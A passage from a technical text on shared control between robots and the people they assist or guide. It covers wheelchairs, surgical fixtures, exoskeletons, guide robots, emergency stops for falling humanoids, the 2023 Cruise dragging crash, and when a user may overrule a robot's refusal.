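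*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) attributes the problem to the order of the steps. The robot chooses its single best action without considering the person, then averages it with the person's command. Even a perfect model of what the person wants would come too late to affect the plan. A robot that considered the handler's preference first would find that the left side was also clear and plan a route there.

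### A wheelchair that blends goals

In *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle*, Jiang, Warnell and Stone (2021) blend destinations instead of motor commands. The joystick of their simulated wheelchair sets the direction of a goal point 2 metres from the chair. If the goal falls on or near an obstacle, the system shifts it towards free space, taking into account how the user has steered over the past second. A path planner then drives the chair to the adjusted goal. At the post, steering left moves the goal left, and the planner takes the chair round that side.

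Jiang and colleagues compared goal blending with a command-blending system that gives the user's command less weight when it appears unsafe. Twenty students drove both wheelchairs with a gamepad, following a path on the ground that neither system was given. The two systems did about equally well at an open doorway. When two pedestrians stood near the door, the path required a sharp turn just in front of it. The command-blending system classified that turn as unsafe and effectively ignored it, so users had to back up and try again 2.29 times on average. With goal blending they backed up 0.12 times, and the chair still avoided collisions.

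The few people who backed up with goal blending had all used the other system first and failed at the same doorway. They told the researchers that they stepped in early because they expected to fail again, although the chair could have got through without backing up. Habits learned with one controller can therefore interfere with using another, which is a reason for caution about software updates that change how a wheelchair shares control.

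Goal blending takes effort because the user has to steer fairly often. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a more distant goal would reduce this effort but make the chair less responsive. The wheelchair was also simulated, so users didn't feel it turn. In a real chair, a user whose body swings the wrong way may grab at the joystick and send a command they didn't intend.

### Walls made of software

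A *virtual fixture* is a boundary or guide that exists only in the robot's software, but that a person holding the robot can feel. Suppose a surgeon and a robot arm hold the same instrument, and a virtual boundary lies between the instrument and an artery to its right. The controller splits the surgeon's push into a part along the boundary and a part towards the artery. It yields to the first and resists the second, so the instrument slides along the boundary like a pencil along a ruler.

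The resistance can work like a stiff spring that acts only beyond the boundary:

F = k × d

where d is the distance past the boundary. With a stiffness k of 2,000 newtons per metre, the surgeon feels 10 newtons at a depth of 5 millimetres. A surgeon who leans on the instrument with 40 newtons gets 2 centimetres past the boundary. The designer therefore has to place the boundary well short of the artery, or make the spring stiffer.

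Unlike blending, a forbidden region leaves the person in full control everywhere outside it. A fixture around the post would stop the handler from walking into it but let them choose which side to pass on. But the robot needs an accurate map. If the artery shifts during the operation, the fixture may resist a safe movement and permit a dangerous one.

### A spring between robot and person

*Impedance control* makes a robot behave as though a spring and a damper connected it to its planned path:

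F = K × (x_planned − x) + D × (v_planned − v)

The stiffness K determines how strongly the robot responds to being out of position, and the damping D determines how strongly it responds to moving at the wrong speed.

For example, suppose a guide robot has a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre and a damping of 40 newton-seconds per metre. If its handler has pulled it 10 centimetres to the left of its path, the handler feels a push of 30 newtons to the right. If they are still drifting left at 0.2 metres per second, the damping adds 8 newtons. The total of 38 newtons is close to the 40 that Hwang and colleagues estimate a robot needs to lead someone.

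At a deviation of 50 centimetres, the spring alone would push with 150 newtons, which could topple an unsteady person. The robot therefore needs an *authority limit*, a cap on the force, speed, distance or time it may use when acting on its own judgement. The planned path also has to change gradually. If the planner suddenly moved the path half a metre to avoid a bicycle, the handler would feel the same 150 newtons even though they had not changed course.

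The right stiffness for a guide robot may depend on the slope. Esposito, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Preferences of a Slope-Aware Variable-Admittance Filter*, tested a four-legged guide robot that adjusts its stiffness and damping to the slope. Their preliminary results favour more stiffness uphill and less downhill, while changes in damping had no significant effect. The participants were blindfolded sighted people, who may lean on a handle differently from experienced blind travellers.

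A person's arm also acts roughly like a spring, so a correction can provoke a counter-push. Suppose the robot's planned position for the handle is 10 centimetres to the right, the handler wants it 10 centimetres to the left, and both have a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre. The handle settles in the middle, with each pushing at 30 newtons. The result is the same as blending with

α = K_robot / (K_robot + K_human)

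although nobody programmed it. Two joined parties average their intentions through the handle, and can average themselves into a post.

Now suppose the handler tenses their arm, doubling its stiffness. The handle moves 3.3 centimetres to the left, and the force rises to 40 newtons. If the robot treats this as an error and doubles its own stiffness, the handle returns to the middle and the force rises to 60 newtons. If the handler's grip then slips, the robot lurches to the right. A robot that meets sustained resistance should consider that the person may be resisting on purpose, and should not stiffen automatically.

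### An energy budget

An *energy tank* is a software variable that limits how much energy the controller can add to the robot's movement. It starts at a fixed number of joules and falls as the controller adds energy. When it reaches zero, the controller can add no more.

Energy is force times distance, so a guide robot with an energy budget of 6 joules can pull its handler with a force of 30 newtons over 20 centimetres. If the robot pulls because it has mistaken a shadow for a car, it has to stop once it has used that energy.

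Choosing the size of the energy budget is difficult. Zanella and colleagues explain that designers set the tank's initial energy below the level that would be unsafe in an impact. In the earlier example of a pinned hand, that limit was 0.13 joules, enough for a 30-newton pull over less than half a centimetre. A useful pull needs 6 joules, but that much energy could also accelerate a 10 kg robot to 1.1 metres per second, nearly seven times the safe speed for a pinned hand.

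Designers can reduce this problem by also limiting power, the rate at which energy leaves the tank. Releasing 6 joules over one second takes an average of 6 watts, but releasing the same energy in a tenth of a second takes 60 watts, which the handler would feel as a jerk. Zanella and colleagues describe virtual valves that cap the power, and a newer tank design that can enforce a strict upper limit on energy or power, but not both at once.

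Some energy tanks refill when the robot brakes or when someone pushes it. The starting amount then no longer caps the total energy the robot can use, so the designer has to account for the returned energy. A tank can also run out halfway through a task, which could leave someone wearing an exoskeleton without support on a staircase.

An energy tank does not limit how hard a robot can push while holding still, because a force does no work unless something moves. A robot could press its handler against a railing indefinitely without using any of the tank's energy, so it needs a separate limit on force.

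Zanella and colleagues warn against confusing safety with *passivity*, the property that a system cannot generate unlimited energy on its own. An energy tank with a huge but finite budget meets this definition but still allows a dangerous burst of energy.

### Tools that decline

Mayol-Cuevas's group at the University of Bristol builds handheld robots, which are tools with a motorised tip and some knowledge of the task. The person carries the tool to roughly the right place, and the tip makes the precise movement. *The design and evaluation of a cooperative handheld robot* (Gregg-Smith and Mayol-Cuevas, 2015) tested one with a flexible, cable-driven arm. The robot can point its tip at the next goal, avoid pointing at a wrong one, or refuse to act.

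Mayol-Cuevas describes a user copying a pattern of red and black tiles who reaches for another black tile when the pattern needs no more. The robot does not pick it up and points to the red stack instead. The correction moves the tool's tip rather than the user's arm, so the user can ignore the correction or put the tool down.

Volunteers tried versions of the robot with different degrees of autonomy for tiling and simulated painting. Bristol Health Partners' *Researchers develop intelligent handheld robots* reports that they tended to prefer the fully autonomous tool, which could correct or refuse a wrong action. But according to IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tools Understand What You Want to Do, Help You Do It*, everyone preferred the automatic mode for painting, while opinions on tiling were divided because some people liked having more control over tile placement. Users also complained that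 the tool would not go where they wanted, especially in the semi-automatic mode, which required the most cooperation.

To avoid such conflicts, the robot has to estimate what the user is about to do. Stolzenwald trained a model on 912 episodes in which 16 people picked up and placed virtual tiles while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The model uses the last four seconds of gaze. When there were at least four plausible choices, it performed as follows:

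| Time before the action | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Placing a tile, just before | 93% |
| Placing, 1.5 seconds before | 80% |
| Placing, 3 seconds before | 64% |
| Picking up a tile, just before | 88% |
| Picking up, 0.5 seconds before | 72% |
| Picking up, 1 second before | 58% |

A robot that acts early has more time to help but is more often wrong. If it moves 1.5 seconds before the user places a tile, it goes to the wrong spot about one time in five.

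The robot stayed still while the model's training data was collected. Once the robot starts to move, its actions may change users' minds, making it impossible to tell whether a prediction was right. Stolzenwald therefore relied on users' frustration as a sign that the robot had predicted correctly. Among the 18 new participants, a robot that chose targets at random was less frustrating than one that deliberately went against its predictions and more frustrating than one that followed them, but neither difference was significant.

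Some participants fought the contrary robot, making more corrective movements than they did with the obedient one. Others began to follow it, and one said, "It was easier because I did not have to think much". If a robot treated that person's compliance as proof that it had guessed correctly, it would reinforce its wrong guesses.

### When the person changes

People's movements also change as they gain skill. Ghonasgi, Mirsky and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Changes in Kinematic Behavior of a Human-Exoskeleton Interactive System*, studied this with Harmony, an exoskeleton whose arm has seven joints. Sixteen right-handed people wore it on their left arm while reaching for moving targets in a video game. The exoskeleton supported its own weight and followed the wearer with mild resistance, like that of water. The game hid the cursor after the first second, and a simulated magnetic field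 pushed the good targets away from the player's hand.

Each person played eight test rounds, 308 practice rounds and eight more test rounds. For every successful reach, the researchers took the half-second around the moment of contact and calculated which joints moved together and in what proportions. They then compared this pattern with the one in the person's last successful reach:

distance = √(1 − (a · b)²)

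Here a and b are vectors of length 1 that describe the two patterns. The distance is 0 if the patterns are the same and 1 if the vectors are at right angles. When a reach needed more than one vector to describe it, the researchers used the closest match.

After practice, scores rose, and the average distance fell in 14 of the 16 people. Their joint speeds became more variable, even as their successful reaches became more alike. A robot that measured skill only by steadiness might therefore rate them as getting worse.

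The study took its reference reach from the end of the experiment, so later reaches may have resembled it partly because they were close to it in time. The exoskeleton also never corrected anyone, so the results don't show how people adapt to a robot that pushes back. A follow-up paper by the same team, *Kinematic coordinations capture learning during human-exoskeleton interaction* (2023), names predicting the effects of the interaction as one of the main obstacles to using exoskeletons for training.

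Two studies of walking suggest why it is hard to predict how a person will respond to an exoskeleton. In *Identifying the Key Biomechanical Features of Movement Adaptation during Exoskeleton-Assisted Locomotion* (2026), all the participants eventually settled into a stable way of walking with a powered ankle exoskeleton, but the time this took and the amount their movements changed varied widely. *A Shank Angle-Based Control System* (2025) found that a soft exoskeleton's forces made people lift their feet more, especially if they had never used an exoskeleton.

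Mirsky concludes that a disobedient robot joined to a person has to determine that person's abilities. If an experienced handler who normally wanders about 5 centimetres from the planned path strays by 20, they probably meant to, and the robot should yield. A beginner who normally wanders by 15 may have strayed that far by accident, and a gentle correction could help. A few weeks later the beginner may be just as steady as the experienced handler, and a robot still using the old estimate will resist deliberate detours. Fatigue can also make a handler less steady within an hour.

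A robot that corrects every mistake may also keep people from learning to avoid mistakes themselves. One user of the 2015 handheld robot felt less responsible in the autonomous mode, because a mistake was "the robot's fault". But neither handheld study later tested people without the robot to see whether they had become worse at the task, so this comment is only weak evidence of dependence.

A robot can also use its estimate of skill to teach. *CANINE* (2026) describes a robot guide dog that coaches its user to get through a doorway. The robot divides the task into finding the door, opening it and entering the room, and adapts the practice to the user's performance. The researchers planned a case study of a totally blind 70-year-old man, with test runs before and after the coaching. Comparing these runs would show whether he and the robot improve together. To measure how much he depends on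 the robot, they would also have to test him without it.

### Guide robots tested with blind users

Cai, Shehan and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation beyond Wayfinding*, built a four-legged guide robot that hands over the lead partway through a task. At a door, it first guides the user to the handle, points its head at it and announces how high it is. When its camera detects the user's hand on the handle, it switches to an adaptation mode and follows the user while they open the door. Obstacles push it away in its calculations, much as they move the wheelchair's goal. Its heading is a blend:

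θ = β × θ_handle + (1 − β) × θ_goal

If the user turns the robot's handle 40 degrees left while the far side of the doorway is 20 degrees right, averaging the two directions equally points the robot 10 degrees left. Once the way is clear, the robot waits for the user to press a button before it leads again.

In the main comparison, eight people who normally use a white cane tried the full robot, a simpler robot that did not adapt, and their own cane.

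| Task | Full robot | Non-adapting robot | White cane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a lift | 22.6 s | 26.2 s | 33.6 s |
| Pulling a door open | 23.7 s | 28.3 s | 26.0 s |
| Pushing a door open | 25.4 s | 42.0 s | 18.5 s |
| Finding a chair | 24.6 s | 27.2 s | 30.7 s |

The full robot was significantly faster than the cane only at the lift, and significantly faster than the simpler robot only at the push door. The robots' times exclude their spoken instructions, so they understate how long a user would take. The full robot's advantage in avoiding collisions was larger. At the lift, cane users averaged 5.9 unintended contacts, while users of the full robot had none.

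The participants also walked a longer route, first with the cane and then back with the robot. They rated the workload at 26 out of 100 with the robot and 63 with the cane. Familiarity with the route may account for part of the difference, because everyone used the robot second.

The button mattered for safety. The simpler robot resumed guiding without asking, and one participant almost lost their balance when it set off while they were pulling a door. Even a small force could have been enough, since someone pulling a door has already shifted their weight. A robot has to check whether the person is ready before it takes back control, most easily by asking.

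*BUDD-e* (Li, Farina and colleagues, 2025) describes a much looser connection. The guide is a 40 kg two-wheeled delivery robot with a winch that reels a partly elastic tether in and out to keep its pull constant. Under impedance control, by contrast, the force grows as the person strays. In a run through a Milan hospital that the researchers describe in detail, the tether's pull never exceeded about 10 newtons. A pull that weak can show a person which way to go, but a tether cannot hold back someone who walks towards the robot.

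Ten visually impaired volunteers gave the robot an average usability score of 86 out of 100. The lowest score, 52.5, came from a man who felt insecure after the tether malfunctioned. The three volunteers with some remaining sight watched the robot and turned before they felt the pull, which sometimes brought them into conflict with it. If the robot treated these early turns as errors, it would be correcting the people who understood its movements fastest.

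### From a signal to a pull

A robot that disagrees with the person it is joined to can signal, resist, hold still or redirect them. These responses differ in how much force they use and how easily the robot can undo them if it was wrong.

| Intervention | Force on the person | If the robot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signal, such as a light tug | About 10 N or less | The person can ignore it |
| Resist | Grows with deviation, for example 30 N at 10 cm | The robot can yield, but a sudden release may unbalance the person |
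| Hold still | Matches the person's push, up to the robot's limit | The robot can let go, but cannot undo a stumble or a missed gap in traffic |
| Redirect | About 40 N to lead someone | The person is already somewhere else |

The more harm an intervention can do when it is mistaken, the surer the robot should be that it is needed. The formula for refusing a command gives a rough guide. Suppose the harm of being hit by a car is rated at 1,000, a needless signal at 1, a needless halt at 10 and a needless pull at 50. If each intervention would prevent the accident, a signal is worthwhile when the chance of a collision is above 0.1%, a halt above 1%, and a pull above about 5%.

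Signals do not always prevent an accident, however, because the person has to notice them and respond. Someone who walks at 1.2 metres per second and needs a second to react covers 1.2 metres before stopping. If the kerb is closer than that, the robot has to hold them back or pull them aside. *Human-Centered Development of Guide Dog Robots* (2025) adds that people can become numb to repeated tactile signals, so if a robot signals at every small risk, the person may not notice when it signals a serious one.

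A robot that pulls a blind handler a few steps to the side can also leave them disoriented after the pull ends, because they keep track of the route partly by knowing which way they are facing. A robot that moves its handler should therefore tell them how far they have moved and which way they now face.

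## What should a robot do when stopping is dangerous?

Designers usually program a robot to stop when its software cannot determine what to do. This works well for most machines. An arm on a factory bench cannot reach anyone new once it is still, and an inspector only has to check that the stop is reliable. But stopping can be dangerous for a robot that has to balance, supports a person's weight, or stands where other things are moving.

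### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power to the motors at once. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on, so the motors can hold their position.

The advantage of a category 0 stop is that it works even if every computer on the robot has crashed, because it only requires a switch to open. Category 1 needs working motors and a working controller until the machine has halted, and category 2 needs them for as long as the machine is stopped. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1, so an emergency stop must end with the power off.

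On most factory arms, brakes clamp the joints when the power goes, and the arm freezes in place. Other robots behave differently:

| Situation | Cut power at once | Halt, then cut power | Halt, keep power on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot walking | It falls | Safe if it sits or kneels first | It stands while its balance control works |
| Leg exoskeleton in mid-step | The joints go limp or lock | Safe if the foot lands first | It holds the wearer on one leg |
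| Arm pinning a hand | The brakes keep the hand pinned | The brakes keep the hand pinned | The hand stays pinned, but the arm can back off |
| Guide robot in the road | The pair is stuck in the road | The pair is stuck in the road | The pair is in the road but can walk on |

In ordinary walking, each foot is in the air for about 0.4 seconds per step while the body moves forward over the other foot. If an exoskeleton freezes then, the wearer cannot put the foot down in front of them and falls forward. For most faults, it is safer to finish the step before locking the joints, so the motors and their controls have to keep working for up to 0.4 seconds after the fault.

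A robot arm that has pinned someone's hand should back away instead of freezing. A force at ISO's limit for a pinned hand compresses the tissue by less than 2 millimetres, so backing off by that much removes nearly all the force, though the person needs a wider gap to pull the hand out. An arm with its brakes on cannot back off, so someone has to release the brakes or push the arm away. The controller must also determine which direction to retreat in, because moving the wrong way presses harder on the hand.

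### The energy of a fall

A *dynamically stable* robot must actively balance to stay upright, so it falls when it loses power. One example is Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot made by Agility Robotics. An early version had an emergency stop and a safety controller outside the robot. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, Digit would fall if communication with that controller failed, which created a new risk. The company then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled halt before cutting power.

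The newest model, Digit 5, weighs 129 kg and is 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. Suppose its centre of mass is 1 metre above the floor when it stands and 0.2 metres above it when it lies flat. These heights are assumptions, since the published specifications do not include them. The energy released in a fall is the weight times the drop:

129 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.8 m ≈ 1,010 joules

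The robot would need to be moving at about 4 metres per second to carry as much energy as it would in a fall. The contact limits given earlier were about half a joule for a free hand, 0.13 joules for a pinned one and 0.11 joules for a head. Most of the energy of a fall would go into the floor and the robot's own frame, but if only a thousandth of the total went into a person's head, that would still be about nine times the limit for a head.

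A fall is much slower than a collision. A stiff pole of Digit's height that starts at a 5-degree lean takes about 1.3 seconds to hit the floor. A robot whose legs go limp would probably crumple faster, and a free drop of 0.8 metres takes 0.4 seconds. Someone who is standing and watching may be able to step away from a slow topple, but someone crouching at a shelf or holding the other end of a box may not.

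The pole's top lands 1.8 metres from its base. The 1.09-metre protective distance worked out earlier for a robot arm allowed only for the time needed to stop. The designer of a biped that might lose power also has to allow for the robot's length if it falls.

Sitting down helps because the motors lower the weight gradually. If the seated robot's centre of mass is half a metre up, toppling would release about 380 joules. That is still a lot, but a seated robot has a wider base and does not need its motors to stay upright.

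### Digit 5

Agility announced Digit 5 on 15 September 2026. Earlier models had to work behind physical barriers, and Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that this one is meant to work without them. The company calls this "cooperative safety", which it defines as sharing a space with people at a safe distance. This is a form of speed and separation monitoring, and it does not guarantee safety if the robot touches someone.

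Digit 5 detects nearby people using cameras, other sensors, and AI software on an NVIDIA computer. It can then move around them, stop, or sit down, and it uses lights and sounds to show what it is about to do. A separate safety controller triggers these responses if someone gets too close. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

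A safety controller can stop an ordinary arm by cutting the power, without help from the arm's main computer. To make a biped sit, it needs something to keep the robot balanced on the way down. If the main computer does the balancing, the fallback depends on the part that may have failed. If the safety controller does it, the controller has to be far more complex than one that opens a switch, and far harder to verify. The launch coverage does not explain how Agility divides the work. It also doesn't include how long Digit 5 takes to sit, how far away it detects a person, or how often it misses one.

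Agility's record so far helps only a little. The company has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites, but with barriers between the robots and the workers. Even if no dangerous failure had occurred in that time, we could conclude only that such failures happen less than once in about 22,000 hours, by the 3/*n* rule of thumb.

The usual targets are much stricter. heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that the safety functions of an earlier Digit met performance level d, the second-highest of five grades of reliability. At that level, the chance of a dangerous failure is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, considers a customer with a whole fleet. If 500 robots each worked 20 hours a day, they would run for 3.65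 million hours a year. At performance level d, the fleet would have between about one dangerous failure every three years and nearly four a year. Such a failure removes the protection, but it hurts someone only if a person is in danger at that moment. However, the figure leaves out cases in which every component works but the software does not recognise a person.

Digit 5 still has to pass certification. NVIDIA says its inspection laboratory will help check the robot's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity against several standards before a third party makes the final assessment. Agility plans to give some customers early access in the first half of 2027 and to put it on general sale by the end of that year. Working safely without a barrier remains a design goal until an outside body has measured how Digit 5 detects people and how it lowers itself to the ground.

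### A dancing robot in a restaurant

Humanoids already perform for the public without barriers. In March 2026, one was dancing at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, when it struck a table and sent chopsticks and condiments flying. Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying* reports that it carried on for about another minute while staff struggled to restrain it. Haidilao denied that the robot had malfunctioned and said staff had moved it closer to a table than usual at a guest's request, leaving it too little room for its routine.

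Jacobs reports in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance* that nobody was hurt. The video shows one employee holding the robot with one hand while using her phone, apparently to find the controls in an app. Two colleagues came to help. Jacobs also mentions a robot in Macau that police led away after it startled an elderly woman, again without injury.

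These accounts rest on short videos and a company statement, which don't show whether the restaurant robot had a stop button or what pressing it would have done. If Haidilao's explanation is right, the robot did what its programmers intended, but in a place where that was unsafe. The people trying to stop it also had to get within reach of its arms. If the robot needed power to stay balanced, cutting the power while three people were holding it would have suddenly left them bearing its weight.

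A remote stop control would have avoided some of this. Koetsier reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on a pendant that lets a supervisor halt a Digit remotely. The robot would still need to stop in a controlled way, because people have a reason not to press a button that makes it collapse.

### A standard for robots that can fall

ISO is drafting a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled robots. This first part covers the robot itself, and a second part will cover installing it for a particular job. ISO divides its standard for industrial arms the same way.

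In June 2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft under review by its experts, with no publication date. National standards bodies still have to vote on a later draft, so the standard will probably not be ready when the first customers receive Digit 5. Agility is helping to write both the standard and an American technical report on the same subject. The company has more experience than most with robots that fall over, but it also has a commercial interest in what the standard requires.

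The draft covers only workplaces that keep the public out or restrict their access, so it doesn't apply to a dancing robot in a restaurant or a legged guide robot on a pavement. It also excludes exoskeletons and robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, although a humanoid driven by remote control can fall just as hard as one that steers itself.

### When moving to safety causes the injury

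If stopping where it is would be dangerous, a robot can try to get somewhere safer first. After a fault or a crash, many driverless cars routinely pull over to the side of the road, which engineers call reaching a *minimal risk condition*. The accident that best shows how this can go wrong involved a car operated by Cruise in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the accident for Cruise, which filed a partly redacted version of the reconstruction with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's findings with those of the law firm that investigated Cruise's response.

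A pedestrian crossing against the signal passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the next lane. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, the last moment at which braking could avoid contact |
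| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Staff at a remote assistance centre connect to the car |
| 5.8 | The car detects a problem with one wheel and starts to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

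In those last seven seconds, the car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

The car set off again because of two errors. The first was that its software wrongly registered the frontal collision as a side impact. The software chose its response partly by where on the car an impact had occurred. After a frontal collision of this kind, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed put, but after a side collision it was meant to pull over into the outermost lane. Recognising a person was not the problem, because the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian when it chose its response. Koopman notes that the car's own body blocked much of the laser scanners' view of the pedestrian just before the impact.

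The second error was in the map. The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the map, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. If either the map or the collision report had been correct, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Images from a wide-angle camera on the left side could have corrected the mistake. They showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. A safeguard meant for mechanical faults stopped the car, because her body was resisting its motion and one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. Without this safeguard, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres.

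Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided hitting the pedestrian, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman is more critical of the car's driving before the collision, and advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible. There is little disagreement about the car's second movement. Exponent found no hardware or software that had failed to work as designed. The car's design made it move off again a twentieth of a second after it had stopped.

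Koopman argues that a car in this position should wait briefly for remote help, and should not move until it has located everyone, including anyone underneath it. Remote staff were connected within 5 seconds of the impact, so a pause of a few seconds would have let them see the scene before the car moved. Cruise had been heavily criticized for earlier incidents in which its cars blocked traffic, so it had reason to want them out of the way quickly. Koopman suggests this pressure may have shaped the design.

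Waiting in the road is also risky, so the robot can compare expected harms, as it does when deciding whether to refuse a command. Suppose dragging someone counts as a harm of 1,000, and waiting ten seconds in a slow city street carries a 0.1% chance of another vehicle hitting the car, with a harm of 200. The expected harm of waiting is then 0.2, and pulling over is better only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. No software could be that sure just after the car has struck what it presumes to be a person and lost track of them. On a motorway, if the chance of a crash were 5% and the harm 1,000, the threshold would rise to 5%, so a 1% chance that someone is under the car would rule out pulling over in the city street but not on the motorway.

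California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, partly because officials said the company had not told them about the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November.

### Ranking the fallbacks

Cruise's cars also had a ranked list of responses to their own faults. With a harmless fault, the car finished its shift. With a more serious one, it completed the trip under stricter limits and then went in for repair. For a still more serious fault, it pulled over. If it had lost part of its ability to drive itself, it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as intersections. If it had lost that ability entirely, it stopped quickly in its lane.

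The strength of this ranking is that each step down requires less of a damaged car, and the last requires only brakes. But the order depends only on what the car can still do, not on who might be near it. Stopping in the lane was the last resort on the list, but with a woman under the wheels, it was much safer than pulling over. A designer therefore needs a ranking for each kind of situation, and has to decide what the robot does when it cannot tell which situation it is in. After any unexplained contact, the best default is usually the action that adds the least movement and that a person can still reverse.

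The next step is to rule out any fallback the robot cannot complete in time. Suppose a person walks towards a humanoid at 1.6 metres per second, and the robot needs 0.3 seconds to react. It should finish its fallback before the person comes within 1.8 metres, which is close enough for the robot to fall on them. The completion times below are invented for illustration.

| Fallback | Time to complete | Person's distance when the robot must detect them |
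|---|---|---|
| Stand still and balance | 0.5 s | 3.1 m |
| Step aside | 1.5 s | 4.7 m |
| Sit down | 2.5 s | 6.3 m |

Sitting is the safest of these once the robot is down, but it needs twice as much warning as standing still. If someone comes round a blind corner 3 metres away, the robot cannot complete any of them in time. Starting to sit at that point could be the worst choice, because the robot would be shifting its weight when the person arrived. It would be better for the robot to slow down before the corner or get a warning from a wall-mounted sensor. Agility and FORT are working on systems that give Digit this kind of warning, using information from beyond its own sensors.

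Designers have to use the longest plausible time in such a table. A robot holding a 20 kg box may sit down more slowly, and one with an almost empty battery may not be able to sit down unless it keeps some charge in reserve. Each fallback also has to work without the part that failed. Standing, stepping and sitting all need working legs, so if a leg motor fails, the robot can only fall, and the remaining protection is clear floor around it or padding on its frame.

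SARA shield verifies a failsafe path before every movement. A balancing robot needs the same guarantee, though it is harder to provide. The robot should not begin a step unless it could still finish in a stable position if something went wrong halfway through.

A guide robot can use the same check to decide whether to leave the kerb. Suppose the road is 7 metres wide, the robot and the person it guides walk at 1.2 metres per second, and turning round takes 1 second. While they are crossing, a car appears that will reach them in 4 seconds. If they have covered 4 metres, the robot should keep going, because they can reach the far side in 2.5 seconds but going back would take 4.3 seconds. If they have covered only 2 metres, it should turn back, because reaching the far side would take 4.2 seconds and going back would take 2.7 seconds.

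If a car is only 3 seconds away, the robot and its handler cannot get clear in either direction when they are between about 2.4 and 3.4 metres from the kerb. To have a way out at every point, the robot has to detect a car at least 3.4 seconds before it arrives, plus the time it takes to recognise the car. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 47 metres in 3.4 seconds. A robot whose cameras can identify a car only within 30 metres should refuse to start across such a road, even when it looks empty, and lead its handler to a signalled crossing.

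## Who should have the last word, the person or the robot?

Suppose a guide robot refuses to cross a wide road because its cameras cannot see far enough to rule out a fast car. Its handler has crossed there every morning for years, hears nothing coming, and pushes the handle forward.

Forcing a robot to stop is rarely controversial, except when stopping is dangerous. It is harder to say whether a person should be allowed to force a robot to carry out a command it has refused, or to give back control it has taken.

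### Which refusals may a user overrule?

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, a position paper by Marija Slavkovik and colleagues, makes the answer depend on the robot's reason for refusing.

| Reason for refusing | May the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes |
| Unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
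| Unethical | Yes |
| Antisocial | Yes |
| Illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

The rows about people's safety rest on the earlier argument that users can accept a risk only for themselves. The rows about ethics and law rest on the idea that machines are tools for carrying out people's will, so a person who understands that a command breaks a norm, and accepts liability, may insist on it. These ideas conflict, for instance, in the paper's example of an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails. The table lets the user insist, even though the recipients, like bystanders, have not agreed to the risk.

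Slavkovik and colleagues describe a guide robot whose handler says "go" while a driver is running a red light. They first conclude that the handler should not be able to force the robot to obey, because obeying would cause serious harm. But under their table, the handler may overrule the refusal because the person in danger is the robot's user.

A handler who insists on crossing the road usually believes that there is no car, and is seldom accepting the risk of being hit. Consent is a good reason to obey someone who knows about a danger and accepts it, but it has no bearing on whether the danger exists. To judge that, the robot needs to determine whether the handler has better evidence than it does.

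The handler may not be the only person in danger. A driver who swerves to miss the handler could hit a cyclist, and that risk moves the refusal into a row of the table where the user has no say. If any risk to others were enough to do this, handlers could hardly ever overrule a robot on a public road, so the table would need to set a minimum level of risk to other people.

A factory arm is an easier case in some respects. If it stops because a colleague is within reach, the operator cannot make it continue. If lifting a beam off a trapped worker would ruin the arm's motors, the operator can order the lift as an emergency. But the table would also let a worker make the arm run faster beside their own hand. A worker with a quota to meet may have little choice but to agree to that, so a factory has reason not to let workers do this even though the risk is their own.

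Who has the last word in the table also depends on who gives the command. Suppose the arm has pinned a worker's hand and refuses to back away because it calculates that moving would press harder on the hand. The trapped worker may overrule it because the risk is their own, but a colleague at the controls may not, because the arm then treats the trapped worker as a third party. However, the colleague might be the only one who can reach the controls.

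Mirsky gives ultimate control to the designers. For example, if a surgical robot may act by itself in an emergency, its developers set the thresholds for doing so, within the regulations. The designers therefore write the rules, but they are not present when a robot and its handler disagree at the kerb. Mirsky also wants clearly defined boundaries, such as requiring a robot that moves among people to always avoid collisions. For a robot that works by touching people, the boundary has to be a limit on the amount and duration of contact.

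### When does it make sense to defer to a person?

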